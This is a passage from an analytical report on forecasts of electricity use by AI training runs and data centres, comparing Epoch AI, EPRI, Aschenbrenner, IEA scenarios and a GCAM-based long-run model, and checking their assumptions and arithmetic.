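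The sites also provide a check on the efficiency rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Dividing this by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power gives 1.43-fold annual growth in efficiency, almost exactly the figure for leading chips. If runs also became 26% longer each year, the computation in a training run using the whole of the largest site would grow 4.1-fold a year.

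The record grows more slowly in the projected rows, doubling about every 17 months from October 2026 to May 2028. This probably underestimates growth, because Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has started, and its *AI data centers* notes that the largest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years. Still, the Wisconsin site would be large enough for the 1 to 2 GW run that EPRI projected for 2028. Reaching 4 GW at one site by 2030 looks feasible, but 16 GW would require either a sixfold increase in under two years or a run spread over several sites.

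### Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster

A year before the joint study, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much bolder extrapolation in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the power needed by the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years, reaching about 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. He expected the 100 GW cluster to cost more than a trillion dollars.

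The 2026 figure was about right, since the New Carlisle site passed 1 GW in October. The 2028 figure is about four times the largest site now under construction. Reaching 100 GW by the end of 2030 would take nearly threefold growth a year from today, compared with about twofold over the past two years. That much power is more than three times the capacity of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025.

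Aschenbrenner's growth rate for computing, about 3.2-fold a year, is close to the 3.3-fold growth at the largest sites. But the projection raises power in step with computing, which assumes that chips stop becoming more efficient. An efficiency gain of 1.4-fold a year between 2026 and 2030 would reduce 100 GW to about 26 GW, which is still above Epoch AI's range but much closer to it.

### From one run to all of AI

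The largest run uses a small part of AI's electricity. EPRI assumed that AI data centres had a capacity of 10 GW worldwide in 2025, about 100 times the largest run. It then projected the total for 2030 in four ways:

| Basis of the projection | Assumed growth per year | World AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed computing capacity, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW |
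| Recent growth in cloud companies' investment | 40% | 100 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence forecast of investment | 5% | 60 GW |

The last two growth rates apply to yearly spending, so total capacity at first grows faster than those rates. Spending at the 2025 level could buy about 10 GW of capacity a year.

The starting point now looks too low. Epoch AI later estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips by their rated power and then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre. Part of the difference comes from the method, because EPRI's comparable estimate used only about 2.1 times the chip's rated power. Chips may also be installed some time after they are sold. But starting from 30 GW, growth of 35% a year would bring the total past 100 GW about a year before the end of 2030.

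Capacity also exceeds actual use. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw around 70% of their rated power on average, so 30 GW of capacity would draw about 21 GW. This is reasonably consistent with the 18 GW average for AI-focused data centres implied by the IEA's figures, since capacity grew throughout the year.

Newer projections are higher. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says that AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, twice the figure in the joint study. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. In its 2026 scenarios, EPRI expects all data centres together to use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, while the top of its 2024 range was 9.1%.

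### What the extrapolation leaves out

The training forecast excludes inference. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each accounted for about a third of AI's power demand. Final training runs are also a small part of development. Ostrovsky reports that they took less than a quarter of the research and development computing budget at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If people start using AI much more, even an accurate forecast of the largest run could miss most of the growth in power demand.

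Several developers also train large models at the same time. EPRI cites a forecast that all training in 2030 will use about five times as much computation as the largest run. A 9 GW run lasting 200 days averages 4.9 GW over a year, so all training would average about 25 GW. If training remained a third of AI's power use, the total would average about 74 GW. This rough calculation gives a total of the same order as the projections from chips and investment.

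The power needed for the largest training run is also growing faster than AI's total power capacity, at 2.6-fold a year compared with 1.64-fold under the study's central rates. At those rates, the largest run's share of the total would rise from about 1% in 2025 to 8% in 2030. By about 2035, one run would need every AI chip in the world, so the two trends can't both continue for long. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

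Leading developers can expand their computing faster than the rest of the industry for a while, because most AI computing probably goes to other companies and uses. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Once they use most of the available computing, they can keep growing this fast only if the whole industry adds capacity faster. Epoch AI argues that this would require dramatic economic changes, as the world already invests nearly $1 trillion a year in AI.

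Funding may limit the growth of training before chip supply does. The cost of training the largest models has grown 2.4-fold a year. xAI's first Memphis cluster cost about $7 billion, and after five years of growth at that rate a successor would cost about $560 billion, more than half of the world's current annual investment in AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. But in August it concluded, based on a study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

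Sites and grid connections are a nearer constraint. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, describes utilities promising 500 MW for 2027, then postponing it to 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers are unavailable. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so one plant could not supply a run at the upper end of the forecast. Developers could link distant sites by optical fibre, as Google has done on a smaller scale. Epoch AI has analysed a hypothetical 10 GW run across a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

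The extrapolation accounts for AI's effect on its own demand only through past growth. Growth since 2018 already reflects how investors responded to better models, and extending that trend assumes they will keep responding as strongly. Their response could weaken if larger models stopped earning enough to cover their costs, or strengthen if AI's feedback effects on income and supply grew.

This omission has little effect on projections for 2028 but a large effect on those for 2040. If the power needed for a single training run grew 2.2-fold a year from 0.1 GW in 2025, by 2038 one run would use as much electricity as the whole world does now. EPRI expects growth in computation to slow by the 2030s unless the economy is drastically transformed. Transformative AI might transform the economy that much, and historical growth rates are of almost no use for predicting growth in that case.

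## The International Energy Agency's projections for data centres

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. The agency estimates how many servers manufacturers will ship over the next few years, then calculates how much electricity all the installed servers will use, instead of extending a growth curve. This ties the projection to what factories can deliver, which is useful up to 2030 but much less so afterwards.

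### Counting servers

The main input is the industry's own near-term forecasts of server shipments, adjusted for shortages, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a report from April 2025. Mytton describes the model as a worldwide extension of the one that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses for the United States. It has roughly three steps:

1. Add expected shipments to the servers already installed, and allow for those that owners retire.
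2. Multiply by the power each server draws in practice, which depends on how busy it is.
3. Add storage, networking, cooling and other equipment in the building.

A million AI servers rated at 10 kilowatts each, running at 70% of that on average, would draw 7 GW and use 61 TWh a year. Servers account for around 60% of the electricity used in modern data centres on average, so the total at average sites would be about 100 TWh. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity at the most efficient large cloud centres but over 30% at some companies' own server rooms. In very efficient data centres, the total for the same servers might be only about 80 TWh.

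The April 2025 report estimated that data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use 945 TWh in 2030 in its central scenario, the Base Case. That is growth of about 15% a year, up from 12% a year over the previous five years. In this scenario, electricity use grows 30% a year for accelerated servers, which contain GPUs or similar chips, and 9% a year for conventional servers. Accelerated servers account for almost half of the total increase. These figures imply that accelerated servers used about 65 TWh in 2024 and would use a little over 300 TWh in 2030. Figures for "AI-focused data centres" are higher because they include all the electricity used on the site.

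The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the projected growth in data centres' electricity consumption. Consumption rises by 240 TWh in the United States and 175 TWh in China, compared with just over 45 TWh in Europe. Worldwide, data centres contribute less than a tenth of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030. Industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning are among the larger sources.

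### Four cases for 2035

Shipment forecasts cover only a few years ahead, so the 2035 figures depend much more on assumptions. Besides the Base Case, three cases vary how fast companies adopt AI, how efficient it becomes and how badly shortages delay construction. The Base Case figure for 2035 comes from Khattak's *AI’s energy hunger redraws map of global power demand*. The growth rates start from 485 TWh in 2025.

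| Case | What differs | Data centres in 2035 | Share of world electricity | Growth per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption, fewer delays in supply and siting | over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% | 13% |
| Base | Central assumptions | up to 1,200 TWh | about 3% | 9% |
| High Efficiency | Same use of AI, better software, chips and buildings | 970 TWh | 2.6% | 7% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply | 700 TWh | under 2% | 4% |

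In the IEA's Base Case, data centre electricity use grows by 15% a year until 2030 and by about 5% a year after that. This slowdown affects the 2035 result more than any part of the server count does.

The High Efficiency Case assumes that people use as much AI as in the Base Case, so it leaves out rebound. It is a reasonable guide to savings from measures that hardly affect the price of AI, such as better cooling, but it probably overestimates the savings from better software.

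In the Headwinds Case, the stock of equipment stops growing after 2030, and efficiency gains offset most of the increase in energy use from running it more heavily. The IEA compares this to the early 2010s. The comparison may be too optimistic, since AI companies can't repeat that decade's move out of inefficient server rooms.

The IEA's highest case is only about 2.4 times its lowest. Andrae and Edler's worst case for 2030 was seven times their best, though they were projecting 15 years ahead instead of ten. The IEA's cases range from 2.5 to 6.1 EJ, all less than 1% of the world's current primary energy use.

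### The 2025 outcome and the 2026 updates

Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, from 415 TWh to 485 TWh, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. This was slightly above the Base Case's average pace. Electricity use by AI-focused centres grew 50%. The agency says the overall result matched its projections, which is mildly encouraging, but one year is a short test and the 485 TWh figure is an estimate.

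The agency's next report, Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), raised the central projection for consumption in 2030 by only 5 TWh, to 950 TWh. Jonathan Koomey reviewed the report, as did staff from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, who can see order books that outsiders can't.

In the central projection, consumption by AI-focused centres triples between 2025 and 2030, reaching 465 TWh. This is average growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If consumption grew 50% again in both 2026 and 2027, it would reach about 350 TWh, and growth would then have to fall to 10% a year to end at 465 TWh. The projection therefore implies that growth will slow sharply and soon.

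The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the agency's main annual report, came out on 19 November and raised the 2030 figure slightly. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts that figure at roughly 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows policies governments have adopted or proposed. AI-focused centres need an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030 and account for three-quarters of the added demand, according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report citing The Guardian.

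The primary energy needed depends on how the electricity is generated. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that in the Outlook's projections for 2030, gas supplies around 60% of US data centres' electricity and coal supplies nearly half the energy for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables supply around 70%. A thousand terawatt-hours is 3.6 EJ. If half of it came from coal and gas plants, which burn two to three units of fuel for each unit of electricity, the primary energy would be about 5 to 7 EJ, or around 1% of today's world total.

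The Outlook's investment figures also imply a slowdown. The world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025 and will have invested about $4 trillion in total by 2030, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If the $4 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year. Five technology companies alone plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres, so the agency evidently expects little growth in spending after 2026.

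The projected spending is fairly consistent with the projected increase in electricity use. EPRI's joint study with Epoch AI estimated that spending at the 2025 level buys about 10 GW of capacity a year, which suggests a price of about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $4 trillion buys 80 GW. Running at 70% of rated power, 80 GW uses about 490 TWh a year, close to the projected increase. This calculation doesn't include the cost of replacing old machines, so either capacity will cost less or spending will have to be higher.

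Data centres are a fairly small part of the Outlook's projections beyond 2030. According to 金融界, cooling accounts for more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035 in all three of the Outlook's scenarios. World electricity use nearly doubles by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, which would bring it to around 57,000 TWh. If data centres still had a 3% share, they would use about 1,700 TWh. If they kept growing at 2025's rate of 17% a year, they would use about 25,000 TWh, over two-fifths of the total. Any projection of their use in 2050 therefore depends mostly on when the forecaster expects growth to slow.

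### Why the projection hardly moved while investment soared

The five companies' capital spending is set to rise 75% in 2026, but the IEA's projection for 2030 rose by only about half a per cent between the two reports. The IEA says shortages have made faster growth less likely in the near term, despite the money available. Shortages also raise prices, so some of the extra spending probably buys the same equipment for more money.

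A data centre needs all of its essential parts, so the scarcest one limits how fast data centres can be built. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging (the step that joins AI chips to their memory) as bottlenecks. The presentation shows the delays on a scale that runs to six years. A data centre takes only two or three years to build, so a developer who starts today may finish the building long before the power line is ready.

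Some developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from gas. Kauf puts planned onsite gas projects for US data centres at 47 GW, but satellite images show that builders have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of them. Gas generators also struggle to follow AI servers, whose power demand can repeatedly change by more than half of rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a reliable onsite plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. This extra capacity would add to demand for turbines, orders for which have already risen 70% in a year. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030.

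Larger gas projects face the same shortage of turbines. Skai.gr reports plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants in the United States, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas-fired capacity.

The companies now depend on outside funding, so a fall in investors' confidence could also slow construction, even if the turbines and chips were available.

Data centres also face local opposition. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that in February 2026, residents of Johor, a Malaysian state with one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, protested about the data centres' water use. On 3 November, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure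 on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

Those votes came months after *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, so they can't explain why its central figure didn't change. They also haven't stopped the boom yet. Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, was still tracking $160 billion of US data centre projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026. Local opposition could matter more for the sites developers would need after 2028, because many of the sites for the next two years are already under construction.

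Completed buildings can also run well below capacity for some time. Operators install servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. According to 金融界, the IEA now tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite and finds that data centre capacity grew tenfold in two years. Electricity use in AI-focused centres grew much more slowly. Part of the gap is probably unused capacity, and part exists because AI also runs at many older sites.

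Shortages are a convincing reason to expect slow growth until about 2028, but a weaker one for 2030, because manufacturers have time to build new turbine and memory factories by then. The increase from 950 to about 1,000 TWh within a year may be an early sign of this.

### How other projections compare

Most rival projections cover only the United States. The table puts them beside the agency's figures for 2030.

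| Source and date | Area | Main input | Data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | World | Server shipments | 945 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 report | World | Server shipments | 950 TWh |
| IEA, November 2026 Outlook | World | – | about 1,000 TWh |
| IEA, April 2025 | United States | Server shipments | 426 TWh |
| EPRI, 2026 | United States | Existing and announced projects | 383–793 TWh |
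| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026 | United States | Equipment count | 649 TWh |

EPRI's wide range comes mainly from its method. EPRI lists existing and announced data centres, then estimates how many of the announced ones developers will finish and how heavily the centres will run. If developers have announced 100 GW, complete half of it and run the sites at an average of 70% of capacity, the new centres use about 310 TWh a year. If they complete 80% instead, the total is about 490 TWh. Mytton calls EPRI's estimate a map of where developers want power, so it is more useful for planning grids than for predicting consumption.

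Mytton expects US data centres to use 400 to 600 TWh around the end of the decade. He distrusts the highest scenarios because companies have a strong financial reason to save electricity. The IEA's US figure is near the bottom of his range.

The Berkeley figure is harder for the IEA to dismiss because it comes from the laboratory whose method the agency adopted. At 649 TWh for the United States, it is about 50% higher than the agency's 426 TWh. Differences in method can't explain much of that gap. A more likely reason is that the agency's figure dates from April 2025 and the laboratory's is a year newer. Substituting the laboratory's figure in the April 2025 Base Case would raise the world total to about 1,170 TWh. For the world total to be 1,000 TWh instead, data centre use outside the United States would have to grow much more slowly than the agency expected, reaching only about 350 TWh.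 It was already about 230 TWh in 2024, and the agency expected China alone to add 175 TWh.

BloombergNEF's latest forecast, 194 GW for US data centres in 2035, is higher still. If that figure is peak demand and the sites average 70% of it, they would use about 1,190 TWh a year, as much as the IEA projects in its Base Case for data centres worldwide in 2035. The two forecasts can't both be right, even though they were made at least 18 months apart in a fast-moving market.

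Forecasts of AI power capacity have to be converted to compare them with the IEA's projections of energy use. The IEA's 465 TWh for AI-focused centres in 2030 is an average of 53 GW, or about 76 GW of capacity at 70% use. EPRI and Epoch AI's four projections ranged from 60 to 140 GW, so the IEA's figure is in the lower part of their range. At the same rate of use, the more recent projection of 100 GW for AI in the United States alone implies about 610 TWh, well above the IEA's figure for the whole world. That projection extends a trend and does not account for shortages of electrical transformers.

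Some disagreement between projections comes only from differences in what they count. The Energy Institute's estimate of data centre consumption in 2025, 788 TWh, is over 60% above the IEA's. If both organisations expected consumption to grow at the IEA's rate, the Energy Institute's figure would reach about 1,540 TWh in 2030, nearly 600 TWh more than the IEA's. Comparing growth rates instead of totals avoids this problem.

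Companies' announcements are the least reliable guide to consumption. In slides from the IEA (2025), the largest data centre under construction would use as much electricity as 2 million households, and the largest announced would use as much as 5 million. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the IET, a professional body for engineers. Developers will surely not build all 140.

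Still, the central projection could be right even if most announced projects fail. According to 金融界, the November Outlook finds that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW. At 70% use, they would consume about 310 TWh a year, nearly all of the growth the agency expects from AI-focused centres by 2030. If developers finished those projects on time, along with a moderate number of others, the projection would be too low.

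### What happens to the cases if AI is transformative

None of the four cases describes an economy changing as deeply as it did during industrialisation. Even in the Lift-Off Case, data centres' consumption grows more slowly on average than it did in 2025. The IEA acknowledges this gap in its *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), which puts the longer-term effects of AI under the heading "Known unknowns". The agency separately estimates that AI's effect on economic growth would add only 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035.

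Up to 2030, this omission probably matters little. If AI became able to do most office work in 2028, companies would immediately want far more computing, but the power lines and many of the chips available in 2030 would depend on orders already placed. The price of computing would rise, and operators would run their existing machines harder. Running AI-focused centres at 90% of capacity instead of 70% would add about 130 TWh to the 465 TWh projected for 2030. That is a large increase for data centres but less than half a per cent of the world's electricity.

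The objection is much stronger for 2035. If AI-focused centres tripled their consumption again between 2030 and 2035, as the agency expects them to do between 2025 and 2030, they would use about 1,400 TWh. Adding the other data centres, with no growth, gives about 1,880 TWh, which is more than in the Lift-Off Case. Since this calculation doesn't assume transformative AI, Lift-Off is a poor upper limit for 2035 and is better treated as a fairly ordinary boom in studies of transformative AI.

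The agency has moved some way towards this view. Its 2026 report says there "could be an even higher upside case after 2030", because manufacturers are investing to relieve the shortages and people are quickly adopting energy-intensive uses of AI. Its summary gives no figure for that case.

Its reasons for caution are also substantial. Efficiency is improving fast, many projects will fail, and lenders may lose patience. The central projection already depends on new uses of AI. Kauf points out that simple text generation takes so little energy that today's data centres could produce more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 0.34 watt-hours per query, at which 485 TWh would be enough for more than 600 queries a day for every adult. Consumption can double only if AI does much more work that nobody reads line by line, such as running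 agents or making video. If agents proved less useful than expected, even 950 TWh could be too high.

Investors don't seem to expect AI to transform energy demand either. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not raised those of energy companies in general, because its demand is too small compared with the rest of the sector. Only some businesses, such as makers of turbines and electrical equipment, have become more closely tied to AI. If investors thought AI would multiply the world's energy use, they would presumably pay more for energy companies as a whole. But they may be looking only a few years ahead, or expect cheap new supply to hold down profits.

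New supply after 2030 is equally uncertain. Data centre operators have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Developers hope to build these nuclear plants largely in factories. If they built every one and ran them 90% of the time, the reactors would generate about 355 TWh a year. That is less than two-fifths of the increase in data centres' annual electricity use between 2030 and 2035 if AI's consumption tripled again, so most of the extra electricity would have to come from gas, solar and other sources.

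## A long-run model with price and income effects

The IEA's four cases end in 2035, and each assumes a level of AI use. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) instead lets demand respond to prices and incomes, and projects US electricity use to 2050. It adds an AI computing industry to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a model of energy, the economy and climate. In the baseline, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of US electricity that year.

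### What the model solves for

GCAM solves for the prices at which supply equals demand. Suppose data centres would buy more electricity than power companies would sell at today's price. The model raises the price, which makes more power stations worth building and leads some customers to use less, until supply and demand match. It balances the markets for energy, water and land together, then moves to the next period. IAMC's *Model Documentation*, from a consortium of climate and energy modellers, traces GCAM back to work that began in 1980. According to IAMC's *Population*, from the same documentation, decision-makers in the model don't know the future, so a power company in GCAM can't build ahead of a boom in demand.

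The demand for an industry's output follows a simple rule, which JGCRI's *Demand for Energy* sets out (JGCRI is the research institute that develops GCAM). From one period to the next,

*growth in demand = (growth in income per person)^α × (change in price)^−ε × growth in population*

where *α* is the income elasticity, *ε* is the price elasticity and each change is a ratio. If income per person rises 10% and the income elasticity is 2.5, demand rises by a factor of 1.1^2.5, or about 27%. If the price rises 10% and the price elasticity is 0.7, demand falls about 6%.

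Kim and colleagues measure the AI industry's output in operations. They convert operations into electricity with the same identity as simpler projections, but they make the number of operations depend on income and price.

### The scenarios and their results

The baseline keeps energy per operation fixed at its starting value. The other cases change either efficiency or the elasticities:

| Case | Efficiency | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
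|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixed | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Rapid | Doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, then stays level | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Slow | Improves about 180% a decade | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Price tests | Fixed | 0.2 and 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Income tests | Fixed | 0.7 | 1.6 and 3.5 |

Changing the price elasticity moves electricity demand by at most 5% in either direction, but changing the income elasticity has a much larger effect. An income elasticity of 3.5 raises mid-century demand by 146%, and one of 1.6 lowers it by 56%, according to chart labels in the workshop version of Kim and colleagues' *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*.

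The +146% and −56% are probably changes in demand by 2100, not 2050. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 multiplies demand by the ratio of final to starting income per person, so a 146% rise means that income per person has grown to 2.46 times its starting level. The −56% implies almost the same income. But the baseline's growth from 420 to 830 TWh is only about 3.5% a year. If population grows 0.4% a year and the price hardly changes, income per person must be growing about 1.2% a year and would take some 75 years to reach 2.46 times its starting level. By 2050 the higher elasticity would add only about 35% to demand.

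The chart of total US electricity, which labels AI's share at values from 5.5% to 22.7%, suggests the same thing. The 10.4% label fits the "roughly 10%" that Kim and colleagues give for 2050, so the higher labels are presumably for later decades.

Kim and colleagues anchored the baseline to other near-term estimates, so its 420 TWh for 2030 is not an independent forecast. It almost equals the IEA's April 2025 projection of 426 TWh for all US data centres. Judged by its electricity use, the model's "AI" industry therefore includes ordinary computing too. The baseline does not reach 649 TWh, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for 2030, until about 2043.

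### When income growth outruns efficiency

Electricity use rises when computation grows faster than operations per joule, and falls when it grows more slowly. Kim and colleagues call these cases demand-dominant and efficiency-dominant, and the boundary between them is the most useful idea in their paper.

The Slow case is a good example. An improvement of 180% a decade makes computers 2.8 times as efficient after ten years, which is 10.8% a year. With income per person growing 1.2% a year, population 0.4% and an income elasticity of 2.5, computation grows by a factor of

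*1.012^2.5 × 1.004 = 1.034*

or 3.4% a year. Electricity use is then multiplied by 1.034 ÷ 1.108 each year, so it falls by nearly 7%. For electricity use to hold steady, the income elasticity would have to satisfy 1.012^*α* × 1.004 = 1.108, which gives

*α = (ln 1.108 − ln 1.004) ÷ ln 1.012 ≈ 8.3*

The threshold can also be expressed as a rate of income growth. These figures ignore the small effect of price:

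| Efficiency gain per year | Income elasticity needed if income per person grows 1.2% | Income growth needed if the elasticity is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (Rapid, until 2035) | about 25 | 12% a year |
| 10.8% (Slow) | 8.3 | 4% a year |
| None (Rapid, after 2035) | any above zero | any above zero |

If "180%" meant that efficiency became 1.8 times as high, the elasticity needed in the Slow case would be about 4.6.

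Kim and colleagues conclude that income-driven demand dominates by mid-century if efficiency gains are slow or level off. In the Slow case, that conclusion depends on very high income elasticities. The charts they use to support their thresholds assume elasticities of 4, 8 and 10, well above the 1.6 to 3.5 in the main tests. At the baseline elasticity of 2.5, AI's electricity use would shrink for as long as the Slow case lasted.

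In the Rapid case, efficiency improves 35-fold between 2023 and 2035 and then stops improving. Electricity use would return to its 2023 level in about 2052 with an income elasticity of 10, in about 2092 with an elasticity of 4, and in the 2120s with an elasticity of 2.5.

### Two elasticities that nobody has measured for AI

Kim and colleagues took the elasticities from other industries. Comparable services had income elasticities of 1.6 to 2.0. The baseline uses 2.5, although the paper's appendix describes values up to 2.5 as a way to explore more aggressive adoption. With an elasticity of 1.8 and the same income growth from 2025, demand in 2050 would be about 19% lower.

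Even an income elasticity of 2.5 is far too low to explain the current growth in AI use. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025 while leading chips became about 1.4 times as efficient, which suggests that computation roughly doubled. If income per person grew 2%, explaining that growth would require an income elasticity of nearly 40. People used AI more because the models had improved and many were trying them for the first time, not because they were 2% richer. The demand rule has no term for model quality or first-time adoption.

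An income elasticity makes more sense once a technology is widespread. By 2050 AI could be a mature industry whose growth mostly follows incomes, and the highest value in the main tests, 3.5, equals the peak that Fouquet and Pearson found for lighting in nineteenth-century Britain. But that growth would start from a level that depends on the earlier boom, which the model leaves out. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* describes a long-run climate model in which equipment for data centres, unlike equipment for every other use of energy, doesn't grow with world output.

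The weak effect of price is mostly a result of the set-up, though Kim and colleagues attribute it to the high fixed costs and continuous operation of AI data centres. Their price tests hold energy per operation fixed and use a single figure for all other costs per operation, with no downward trend. Little in the tests would therefore change the price of computation, and when the price is steady, its elasticity can't affect demand much. A 5% change in demand when the elasticity changes by 0.5 implies that the price changed by only about 10% over the whole period.

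Falling prices could easily affect demand for computation more than rising incomes do. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computing each year, after inflation. After twenty years at that rate, a dollar would buy about 725 times as much. People would then buy 3.7 times as much computation if the price elasticity were 0.2, 100 times as much if it were 0.7, and about 2,700 times as much if it were 1.2.

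Their conclusion that taxes or other price measures would do little to restrain AI's electricity use is more robust. In one check, they set other costs at two to four times the cost of electricity, which makes electricity 20% to 33% of the total. A 50% rise in the electricity price would then raise the cost of computation by 10% to 17%. With a price elasticity of 0.7, that would cut demand by only 6% to 10%.

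### Why the Rapid case looks implausible

Kim and colleagues say that the Rapid case drives demand to "implausibly low levels" and treat it as a stress test. If its efficiency gains begin in 2023, electricity use in 2050 is about 24 TWh (830 ÷ 35) plus a little rebound, compared with the 176 TWh that US data centres used in 2023. The same calculation for the Slow case gives about 50 TWh, also well below present use.

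Efficiency in the Rapid case doubles every 2.34 years, or improves by 34% a year, which matches the historical trend for AI supercomputers. The Slow case assumes a 2.8-fold improvement per decade, which is much slower than any of the historical trends for AI hardware.

The more likely mistake is in demand. Computation grows only about 3.5% a year in the baseline, so with any realistic improvement in efficiency, energy use would fall. The baseline avoids this by assuming no improvement. Its 830 TWh could still turn out to be right, because it greatly underestimates both growth in computation and efficiency gains, and these errors push the result in opposite directions.

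### AI doesn't raise income in the model

The paper's subtitle refers to a "post-AGI" world, one with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In such a world, AI would probably raise incomes, and higher incomes would raise demand for AI. GCAM, as Kim and colleagues describe it, includes only the second effect.

They cite version 5.1 of the model. The user enters population and the growth of income per person, and the model uses these to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output. JGCRI's *The GCAM Macro-Economic System* explains that information flows one way, so neither the price nor the quantity of energy affects GDP. *GCAM-Macroeconomics*, a set of slides from the model's developers (Edmonds, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), says that before version 7.0, GDP stayed the same whatever happened in the other sectors.

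A newer version would only partly fix this. Since version 7, GDP can respond to the supply of energy services and to investment, but JGCRI's *Economy* still lists labour productivity growth among the outside assumptions. Software that doubled what each office worker produced would leave GDP unchanged unless the user also entered higher productivity. No other industry in the model uses the AI industry's output as an input, either. Kim and colleagues write that models should treat AI as an input to other industries, but in their own set-up the economy simply consumes it.

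Users could add the missing link by entering a rise in productivity from AI, much as Edmonds and colleagues used the newer version to work out how heat stress on farm crops and workers changes GDP. The threshold table gives a rough idea of what would happen. With an income elasticity of 2.5, income per person would have to grow by more than 4% a year to outrun the Slow case and by more than 12% to outrun the Rapid one. Some forecasts of growth under transformative AI reach both thresholds, while ordinary US growth stays below 4%.

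### The energy per operation

A footnote in the paper contains a slip in the units. Kim and colleagues give energy per operation in exajoules per yottaFLOP, where a yottaFLOP is 10²⁴ operations, and describe this as equivalent to joules per operation. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, so the two differ by a factor of a million:

*7.7 × 10⁻⁵ EJ per yottaFLOP = 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation*

The error seems to be only in the footnote. If each operation took 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ joules, 830 TWh would be enough for only about 4 × 10²² operations a year, which one or two H100 chips could perform.

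Even after conversion, the model's figure of 77 trillionths of a joule per operation is high. An H100 uses about 0.7 trillionths at its peak 16-bit speed, roughly a hundredth as much. That comparison is a little unfair, because the model's figure covers the whole data centre and real chips run below their peak. If the chips account for 40% of a site's power and reach 40% of their top speed, an operation takes about 4.4 trillionths of a joule, and the model's figure is still 17 times too high.

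Part of the reason is that Kim and colleagues relied partly on data about scientific supercomputers. One of their sources, *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024), studied the rankings of such machines. The most efficient one in 2023 performed 65 billion operations per joule, or about 15 trillionths of a joule per operation. The rankings are based on a test that solves large systems of equations with 64-bit numbers, and operations on these take far more energy than operations on the shorter numbers in AI models. Kim and colleagues started from about 38 trillionths of a joule per operation, then doubled it so that the model's electricity use would match the statistics.

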